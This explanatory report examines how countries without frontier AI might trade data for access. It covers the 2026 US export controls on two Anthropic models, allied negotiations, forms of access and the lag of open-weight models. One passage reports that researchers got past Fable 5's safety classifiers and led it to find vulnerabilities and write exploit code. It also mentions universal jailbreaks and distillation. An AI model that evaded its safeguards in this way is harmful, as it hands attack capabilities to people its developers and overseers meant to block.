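# How trailing nations trade scarce data for access to frontier AI

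## The technology gap and what each side has to offer

In August 2026 Ukraine agreed to open a large collection of combat images to British companies and researchers in return for promised support from Britain's universities, researchers and technology firms (Prime Minister's Office, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, 2026). A month later, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to twelve British defence firms may train AI models on the images, but only inside Ukraine's own protected system.

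The agreement is one instance of a wider bargain. A few companies in the United States and China build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Each of these two states, together with the companies under its jurisdiction, is a leader. Most other countries are trailing states, which cannot build a frontier system and must get one from a leader or do without. Leaders sell the use of their systems widely, but they set the terms and can change them. A trailing state that wants firmer terms needs something to offer in exchange. Some have data that developers cannot collect, buy or simulate at reasonable cost, such as combat footage, the health records of a whole population, or text in a language with few speakers. It is hard to turn such data into access, meaning a right to use, test, host, modify or help govern a frontier system, and to keep that access once the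 leader has the data.

Britain is not a leader in AI. Google bought its best-known laboratory, DeepMind, for around $500 million in 2014, and Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, treats the sale as an example of a country that could build such a company but not keep it. Ukraine has therefore found a partner that has more AI expertise than it does but is still some way behind the frontier.

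### What goes into a frontier model

A developer needs computing power, skilled people, algorithms and data. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, count computing power, talent and data as the core inputs. They are 29 researchers and policy specialists who want mid-sized economies to build a frontier model together, an aim worth keeping in mind when reading their figures.

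Computing power comes from many thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Running a finished model costs more as more people use it, so a small country's bill is small. Most states are shut out by the cost of training, which is the same whether the model later serves five million people or five hundred million. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the most expensive computing cluster from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. These projections extend past growth rates and may be far too low. For 2026 they put the most expensive training run at a little over $1 billion, but Abecassis and colleagues note that the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American developer, expected runs of $5–10 billion by then.

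Money and chips are not enough without skilled researchers. Meta had plenty of computing power and data but still struggled to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think this was partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. They are encouraged that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes researchers from other countries who now work in the United States. Chatham House is more doubtful and thinks smaller countries cannot match American pay.

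Algorithms are the methods a developer uses to turn chips and data into a model, including the network's design, the training recipe, and the many small fixes that keep a large run from failing. Leading companies mostly keep them as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot look them up in patent filings. Better methods can make up for some shortage of the other inputs, as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France showed by coming fairly close to the frontier on smaller budgets.

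Better data can help make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than xAI's Grok 4. Its developers pruned and curated their data and removed duplicates, and the model did about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure only part of a model's ability, but the result helps explain why a developer might give something valuable for a modest-sized dataset.

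Data enters an AI system at four stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, code or images from an enormous general collection, most of which developers can find on the public internet. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set chosen for a purpose, often answers that specialists wrote or graded. Abecassis and colleagues call such expert labelling the most expensive data and the hardest to get. In retrieval, the system searches a store of documents, such as a country's court rulings, for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model with the question, without changing the model's parameters. Feedback from deployment records what happened when people used the system, such as which answers a doctor corrected or which vehicles a drone's software mistook for tanks.

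The internet already supplies most of what pre-training needs, so a trailing state has better prospects of offering something useful at the three later stages, where a small amount of the right material can make a difference. One exception is text in a language that barely appears online.

### How wide the gap is

The technology gap is the distance between a leader and a trailing state. The idea goes back to 1961, when the British economist Michael Posner asked in *International trade and technical change* why countries with similar land, labour and capital trade manufactured goods. Posner answered that an innovation gives one country something to sell until the others learn to copy it. Posner assumed that every country already has some version of the industry. In a country without one, Posner wrote, nobody would have the skills, the equipment or the incentive to copy the innovation, and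 the learning period would be infinite. Many trailing states are in that position with frontier AI.

One can measure the gap as a difference in capability on a given date, or as the time a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Medium 3, released by the French company Mistral in May 2025, scored about 135. OpenAI's o3, then three weeks old, scored about 147, or 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 134 in October 2024, so by the second measure Medium 3 was roughly half a year behind. Neither figure is exact, because the margin of error on Medium 3's score ran from 125 to 136.

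Most published measurements compare the two leaders, the United States and China. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's index, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A week later, EconoTimes reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) that another Chinese model had caught up with an American one within 93 days. These reports can both be true, because the 93 days concern one particular American model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 11 to 12 points below the best closed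 models on a separate index.

For a trailing state, the more useful comparison is between open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, and closed models, whose developers keep the parameters to themselves. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a trailing state rejects every leader's terms, it can still download an open-weight model. This is its outside option, meaning what it gets without an agreement, and the lag roughly measures what the state forgoes by relying on that model. The smaller the lag, the less the state should be willing to give up for access.

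The four-month figure probably makes that option look better than it is. A state that downloads a model still has to find the chips to run it. An average over many benchmarks can also hide a large deficit in one field. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release that July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Companies may also stop releasing open models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press them to withhold parameters as models become more dangerous, much as governments once restricted nuclear technology and cryptography.

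### Where the computing power is

Abecassis and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the United States controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The US and Chinese shares match Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters. The memo's chart, which uses October data, measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. It shows 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined. These add up to about 1.4 million, but Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million, so the chart covers only a small part of it.

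A study from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US figure is close to the older estimate, which used a different method. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that China's share fell from 15 to 10 per cent. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

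Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even a data centre in a trailing state may well belong to one of them. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A state that buys the same amount of computing power every year therefore sees its share of new capacity shrink by 60 per cent annually.

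### Why trailing states want to take part

Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between adopting foreign AI systems, which gives the leader a hold over the trailing state, and avoiding them, which leaves that state behind in productivity, science and arms. The economic motive for seeking access is probably the most widely shared. Companies that use weaker models than their foreign rivals have higher costs, and if automation sends profits abroad, the trailing state has to deal with the unemployment without that money. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) are more hopeful, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. If they are right, a state loses little by not building its own frontier models, provided it has reliable access to foreign ones.

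Governments want the same systems for tax collection, health care and schools. The risk is greater there than in business because citizens cannot opt out of a public service that runs on a foreign model, whereas a company can change its supplier.

Defence and cyber security differ from the rest because they depend so heavily on how a country's AI compares with its adversaries'. A hospital gains from a good model even if every other hospital has a better one, but a team defending a power grid may not if the attackers have the better model. Abecassis and colleagues raise the possibility that AI-enabled attacks will make conventional cyber defences obsolete. Even where open-weight models are capable enough, they do not fully meet the need because some licences restrict their use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military uses.

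Some states also want a say in how the technology works. Developers decide what a model learns from, which behaviour training rewards and whose cultural norms shape its answers, and every application built on the model inherits those decisions. Another fear is being cut off. A provider can restrict, degrade or end its service, and the withdrawal of access to American models in June 2026 set a precedent. Dependence can also expose a country's data. Liu (2026) points out in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that the US Cloud Act can reach data outside American territory if it is on American-owned servers.

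Analysts disagree about how far a state should go to escape this position. Abecassis and colleagues think that only a joint project among mid-sized economies offers a way out. Liu calls complete self-reliance an illusion, and Chatham House, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), also considers some dependence on the two leaders unavoidable. It advises states to gain more control within that dependence by specialising in one part of the supply chain, siding with one leader, sharing sovereignty with other states or mixing suppliers. Trading data for access fits this second view. It could also fit the first, because a group of states would negotiate better terms for access if it had a respectable model of its own to fall back on.

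### What they can offer besides data

Many states have something better than data to offer. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers the most leverage, since electricity could become the main bottleneck for AI by 2030. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Sweden, Canada and Finland have cool climates that reduce the electricity a data centre needs. Other states hold chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that advanced chips require, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Liu adds rare earths and silicon (Germany and South Korea purified about 69 per cent of China's) and the packaging and testing of finished chips, where Vietnam wants to raise its world share from one to eight per cent in ten years. A government can also offer customers, though a large population does not guarantee a large market. Chatham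 House cites Indonesia, where gaps in skills and literacy hold back adoption among more than 280 million people. Governments can also let developers test systems under supervision in places such as roads, airspace or hospitals. Unlike a dataset, most of these goods cannot be copied, so the buyer has to keep coming back. But they can lose their value if the owner uses them as a threat. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own industry to replace them.

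## How access to American models was granted and withdrawn in 2026

In June 2026, Washington cut off all foreigners from two of the most capable AI models in the world. America's allies could not build a replacement, as South Korea had done before. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls lasted eighteen days. Since then, allied governments have negotiated with Washington for access that they used to arrange with the companies.

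### From a limited release to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. By mid-June they included health, power, water and communications providers in more than fifteen countries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that only a few governments, including Britain's, could evaluate the model at first, while EU institutions openly demanded access.

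On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for new models. Developers could show a model to the government up to thirty days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would get it early (S&P Global, 2026). Agencies had not yet worked out the details when Anthropic released its next two models a week later.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that spot and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The American government and UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

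Researchers at Amazon then got round the safeguards, prompting Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that also represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

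### Whether the danger justified the order

Lutnick said he feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report on the letter carried by the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details.

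The government had reasons to worry beyond the Amazon finding. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic ranks above all but the most skilled human specialists. Anthropic also concedes that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak one day, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour at once. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had been less than cooperative when officials asked for a fix, and that the administration acted "reluctantly" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*).

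Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), however, reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in the same test, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. If so, the technique gave Chinese intelligence nothing it could not get from Chinese models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Earlier in the year, the government had also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These facts do not prove that the security concern was a pretext, but they make the government's motive harder to judge from abroad.

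### How a private letter became an export control

The Commerce Department got its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS publishes a list of many of the items it controls, which exporters can check for their products.

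An "is informed" letter is quicker and more private. In it, BIS tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

In the letter to Anthropic, Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this second power before. Lutnick applied the controls to foreigners living in the United States by using the idea of a "deemed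 export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as sending it to that person's home country.

All of this went beyond earlier practice. Under a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, Commerce would have controlled a model's weights (its trained parameters). It had never treated a whole model as the controlled item, or the use of a model over the internet as an export. When someone sends a question to Fable 5, they receive an answer, but the parameters stay on the provider's server. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm also notes that a bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security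 Act, would give BIS power over remote use, which implies that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. Finally, the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's requirement applied equally to Canadians, Japanese and Russians.

Commerce can argue that access to a model amounts to an export because of distillation, which copies a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. On this view, a user with enough access can take much of what the parameters contain. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that giving a foreigner a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back to the source code. This comparison is stronger as a legal argument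 than as a reason not to worry about copying, since Anthropic says the copying is already happening.

On 18 June four members of Congress signed a letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether Commerce had completed the interagency review and given the public notice that the Act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. They also asked who in the administration could restore access. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Applications for export licences normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well, but BIS could stop the exports without consulting them.

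Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). So no judge has ruled on whether using a model from abroad is an export, and Commerce remains free to act again on the theory that it is.

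### The trusted partners

Leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the letter. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners might be countries or companies. A country with trusted status could plan on having access, but if the partners were companies, Washington would decide which hospital or bank in that country got the model.

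On 26 June, Lutnick issued an exemption that covered only Mythos 5. It went to American organisations that, according to Anthropic, operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. It also extended to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The exemption therefore allowed a German engineer at an American power company to use Mythos 5 but did not cover German power companies.

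Allies had meanwhile been giving Washington support it wanted on AI. On 25 June, with the controls still in force, 35 countries signed an American-led declaration on AI (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). By then the EU, Germany, Japan and the United Arab Emirates had joined Pax Silica, the American initiative to secure the minerals, chips and other supplies that AI needs, but their membership did not get them included in the exemption of 26 June.

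The restrictions also spread to a second company when the White House asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. Even Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned against abandoning the previous year's strategy of winning the AI race by favouring innovation (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

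Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to the American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed restoring access for other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign.

### What the allies objected to

The European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos through Glasswing at the beginning of July. In the meantime it had GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the EU's legislation was "not up for negotiation", which suggests that Brussels expected its AI rules to come up in any talks about access. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls instead of having them imposed.

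Allies were thinking about access again before the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, though Stanciuc, writing two days earlier, expected the official programme barely to mention it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that whatever AI makes possible for adversaries is also possible for allies if they move first. Allies cannot do that while they are waiting for permission. European banks and power grids often run the same software as American ones, so any flaw that an American organisation finds with Mythos may exist in Europe too, and Europeans depend on someone telling them about it.

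Washington also argues that it needs time. During a government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, which gives the government good reason to repair its own networks before more people, even allies, get the tool. That supports a delay of weeks or months while the repairs are made. It gives less support to leaving allies without a date or keeping the rules from them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in August the White House decided not to publish its finished framework for evaluating advanced models and to give the details only to participating companies. Trump offered a blunter explanation, telling Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs.

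### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

Since Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, leading developers had voluntarily let it test models before release, a privilege that most governments lacked. In late September the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to a senior official, the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its June launch, so either the policy was newer than that or American testers had gone first.

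By then Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. A short delay can do a lot of damage to a testing institute. The executive order gives the American government up to thirty days to review a model before release. If the review takes all of that time, British testers get the model no earlier than everyone else.

The White House reversed the ban within three weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the newspaper's explanation that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes. The lobbying may have mattered less than that explanation suggests. Two days before the report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, and *US reverses course on Britain’s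 testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) treats the reversal as part of a general softening towards safety work. Britain also had expertise to offer, since its institute can find faults in a model that the developer and American testers have missed, but nobody has said publicly that this decided the matter.

### Two agreements in November

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. The governments included Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States did not sign. The developers agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, and the signatories promised to publish their non-sensitive findings in a common format. The declaration gives no government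 a right to test any particular model, and it would not help an American company refuse a request like the one in September.

About a week later the United States concluded its own accord, the San Francisco Declaration, as part of Pax Silica. The first reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), listed nine governments: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Singapore as a tenth. An American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to join the following week, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

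Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed to identify AI technology and infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and to protect it together, through five working groups and without any immediate trade restrictions. For a trailing state, the agreement mostly imposes duties. The reported terms contain no promise of American models in return for guarding its ports and chip factories against China, though its government may well hope for goodwill.

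### Who decides, and at what price

By the summer of 2026 a foreign government had to persuade both the developer and Washington, and it was not always clear which office in Washington. The order to Anthropic came from Commerce, and the request to OpenAI came from two White House offices. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that AI companies were confused about which agency was directing regulation. In July a source told CNBC that developers would need the government's approval for their lists of early users, but a White House official insisted that participation was "voluntary" (both statements appear in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the scheme, which suggests that participation may be less voluntary than the official claimed.

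Decisions about access can also change faster than governments can negotiate. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Lutnick's letter arrived. American infrastructure operators waited fourteen days for an exemption, and the rest of the world waited eighteen days for Fable 5. As of early December 2026, Commerce still has the power it used in June.

Anthropic made the clearest concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. When the controls ended, it also promised the American government expanded early access to important new models, quick warnings about jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a significant allocation of computing power. Anthropic presents these promises as cooperation, some of it already under way, and does not call them a condition of the settlement. An ally could reasonably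 suspect that they helped secure it.

Allied governments got access without any published requirement to give something in return. The conditions on record are that Washington must approve the recipient and that American testers go first. The only term involving data lets Anthropic keep Fable 5 customers' data for thirty days to investigate jailbreaks. It applies to Americans and foreigners alike, and customers get no better terms for accepting it. None of the accounts of the G7 talks, the June exemption, the British reversal or the San Francisco Declaration mentions an ally offering a dataset, so it is unclear from them whether Washington would have accepted one.

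## Choosing what kind of access to ask for

The companies that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 had ordinary customer accounts, the weakest form of access a leader grants. Leaders demand more in return for stronger forms or refuse to grant them, and few trailing states need them all. The access a state should ask for depends on what it wants to do with the system and how well it could manage without an agreement.

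### Eight forms of access

The table orders the forms of access by how much control a leader gives up, from least to most. A state can skip steps. Britain's testers examined models before release without holding the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights but no say in how the developer trains the next one.

| Form of access | What the trailing state can do | Cost or risk for the leader | How the leader can end it |
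|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use over the internet | Whatever other customers can do | Little, since customers pay; some misuse and copying | At once |
| Guaranteed or priority use | Plan services around a fixed capacity, price and date for new models | Less freedom to move scarce chips elsewhere | By breaking the contract, pleading a shortage or obeying a government order |
| Early testing | Study a model before release and prepare defences | Delays, and leaks about unreleased abilities | By not sending the next model |
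| Operation on servers inside the country | Keep sensitive questions and answers at home | Thieves may reach the weights more easily | By remote shutdown if the developer runs the servers, otherwise by withholding updates |
| Right to fine-tune | Adapt the model to a language, legal system or military procedure | Further training can weaken safeguards | By ending access to the underlying model |
| Possession of the weights | Run, study and alter the model without permission | Permanent loss of control over that copy | It cannot recall the copy, only refuse newer versions |
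| Share in development | Place researchers in the project and learn its methods | Trade secrets leave with those researchers | By excluding the state from the next project |
| Vote in governance | Influence who gets a model and under which safety rules | Slower decisions and loss of sole control | By changing the project's rules or outvoting the state |

Ordinary use is a poor basis for a public service. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, points out in *Import Imperatives* that young companies set the terms and are still experimenting with their prices and products. Leicht wants governments to sign framework agreements with major developers that cover the government's own supply and set guarantees for private companies. To keep prices fair, the state must also be able to change supplier, so it should not let a data-centre deal tie it to one developer's models.

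Shortages are harder to guard against. Running a model takes chips that the developer could use for training or for customers in its own country, and a state cannot stockpile AI capability. A contract can reserve capacity, but a developer that wants to cut supply can blame a shortage, and the customer would struggle to disprove it. Leicht therefore advises buying from suppliers in several places. Leicht thinks no country could afford, in peacetime, to protect itself fully against a complete cut-off. But a country can run its most important security uses on secure domestic servers, and a group of allies can keep a somewhat weaker developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback.

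The United Arab Emirates has probably gone furthest with a negotiated arrangement. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme led by OpenAI. Its terms include access to advanced models, and Chatham House credits its capital, energy and location for them. Leicht considers most of the other Stargate agreements too limited to supply a whole economy.

A data centre inside the country does not by itself give the government the right to use it. The owner may fill it with foreign customers, and an American developer remains subject to American orders wherever its servers are. The contract has to specify how much capacity the state gets, who controls the machines, and whether the model keeps running if the developer disconnects. In return, a host can offer to get power to the site quickly. Using a financial model of data centres, the Carnegie Endowment (2026)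 found that how soon a site gets power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over the site's life.

Early testing gives a state knowledge that customers lack, because the most capable models are often unreleased (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*). Bello urges Canada and the EU to demand visibility into these models together. But permission to test a model does not include everyday use. A state's testers might learn that a new model can break into a certain type of power-station controller, yet have no right to use the model to check the country's own stations.

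The leader can grant a right to fine-tune while giving up fairly little if the training takes place on the developer's servers, since the weights never leave them. The trailing state should keep its training data and test questions so that it can repeat the work on another model. A share in development and a vote mostly appear in plans for joint projects, and those plans do not always offer both. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out a plan in which outside countries could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights.

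### How far open-weight models trail

A state with no agreement can download an open-weight model. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the state can then run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects measurements of how far these models lag behind the frontier, and UK AISI has measured the lag in hacking skills.

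| What the researchers measured | Published | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability (UK AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Spatial reasoning, tested on furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

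The range in UK AISI's result comes from two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate problems, such as finding a flaw in a web application. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than problems to test models on. Still, a real attack looks more like the network test, so a defender should probably plan on the longer lag.

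UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests. But it warned that the result did not show whether they would match the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's later figure, for the newer GLM-5.3, is near the top of UK AISI's range. The lag behind developers' unreleased models must be longer, since outsiders cannot put those models on these charts.

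The lag between closed and open-weight models also limits the value of a copy of a leader's weights. If it stays between four and seven months, a state that received the best closed model in December 2026, without later versions, could download one at least as good for free by the summer of 2027. For most uses, a right to updates is therefore worth more than a copy of the weights. Systems that must keep working if access is cut off are an exception, but an open-weight model may be enough for them.

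A state can rely less on getting new open models than on keeping the copies it already has. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and Leicht asks whether China will keep releasing them once other countries depend on them. American companies struggle to meet their revenue targets while giving away their best models.

### What China offers

For many developing countries, price matters more than the last few months of progress. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that Washington is concentrating on the frontier and neglecting adoption, and that African developers choose models by affordability, access and control. Chinese models are much cheaper. One attempt at UK AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models,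 although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

The risk depends on where a country runs the model. Beijing cannot switch off a Chinese model that runs on a ministry's own machines, but it could restrict one that a Chinese company hosts. Leicht does not think China has a competitive programme of AI exports yet, so a state should not assume that a Chinese supplier would guarantee it capacity on the terms it wants from an American one. Chatham House warns that states that mix American, Chinese and European suppliers may also arouse suspicion in all three places, especially when the systems serve defence or critical infrastructure. A government that threatens to turn to China may get a better price from Washington for an AI school tutor but lose its chance of getting a restricted cyber model.

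### Building a national model

Few countries could build a frontier model alone, and those that try still depend on others. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a supercomputer that the Emirati group G42 agreed in February 2026 to set up in India. It has Emirati funding and American chips, and its data is governed by Indian rules. Joshi treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. By that standard India gains a good deal, because it controls where its data goes and which projects get computing time, even though it still needs foreign chips.

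A national developer can follow the frontier more cheaply by copying methods that have already worked. Leicht is unsure how long that can last, because the leading companies take most of the revenue while the cost of following them keeps rising. Brookings reported in September 2026 that five American technology companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects that year, and doubted that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars would change much.

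Leicht argues that the worse danger is political. A government that has invested a few hundred million in a national champion will be tempted to wait another year for results and meanwhile make its ministries and companies use an inferior product. This is a stronger argument against protecting a national model than against having one. A modest national model kept as a fallback improves a state's bargaining position only if it beats the best open-weight model at something the state needs, such as handling its own language or law.

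### The case for a joint model

Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies share the cost of training a model, which none of them can afford alone, and that each then pay to run the finished model at home. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or researchers and receive licensing rights in proportion. Members of CERN, the European physics laboratory, similarly contribute according to their means. Countries would not have to pool sensitive records, because with federated learning, which the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are developing, each centre trains on its own data and shares only what the model has learned.

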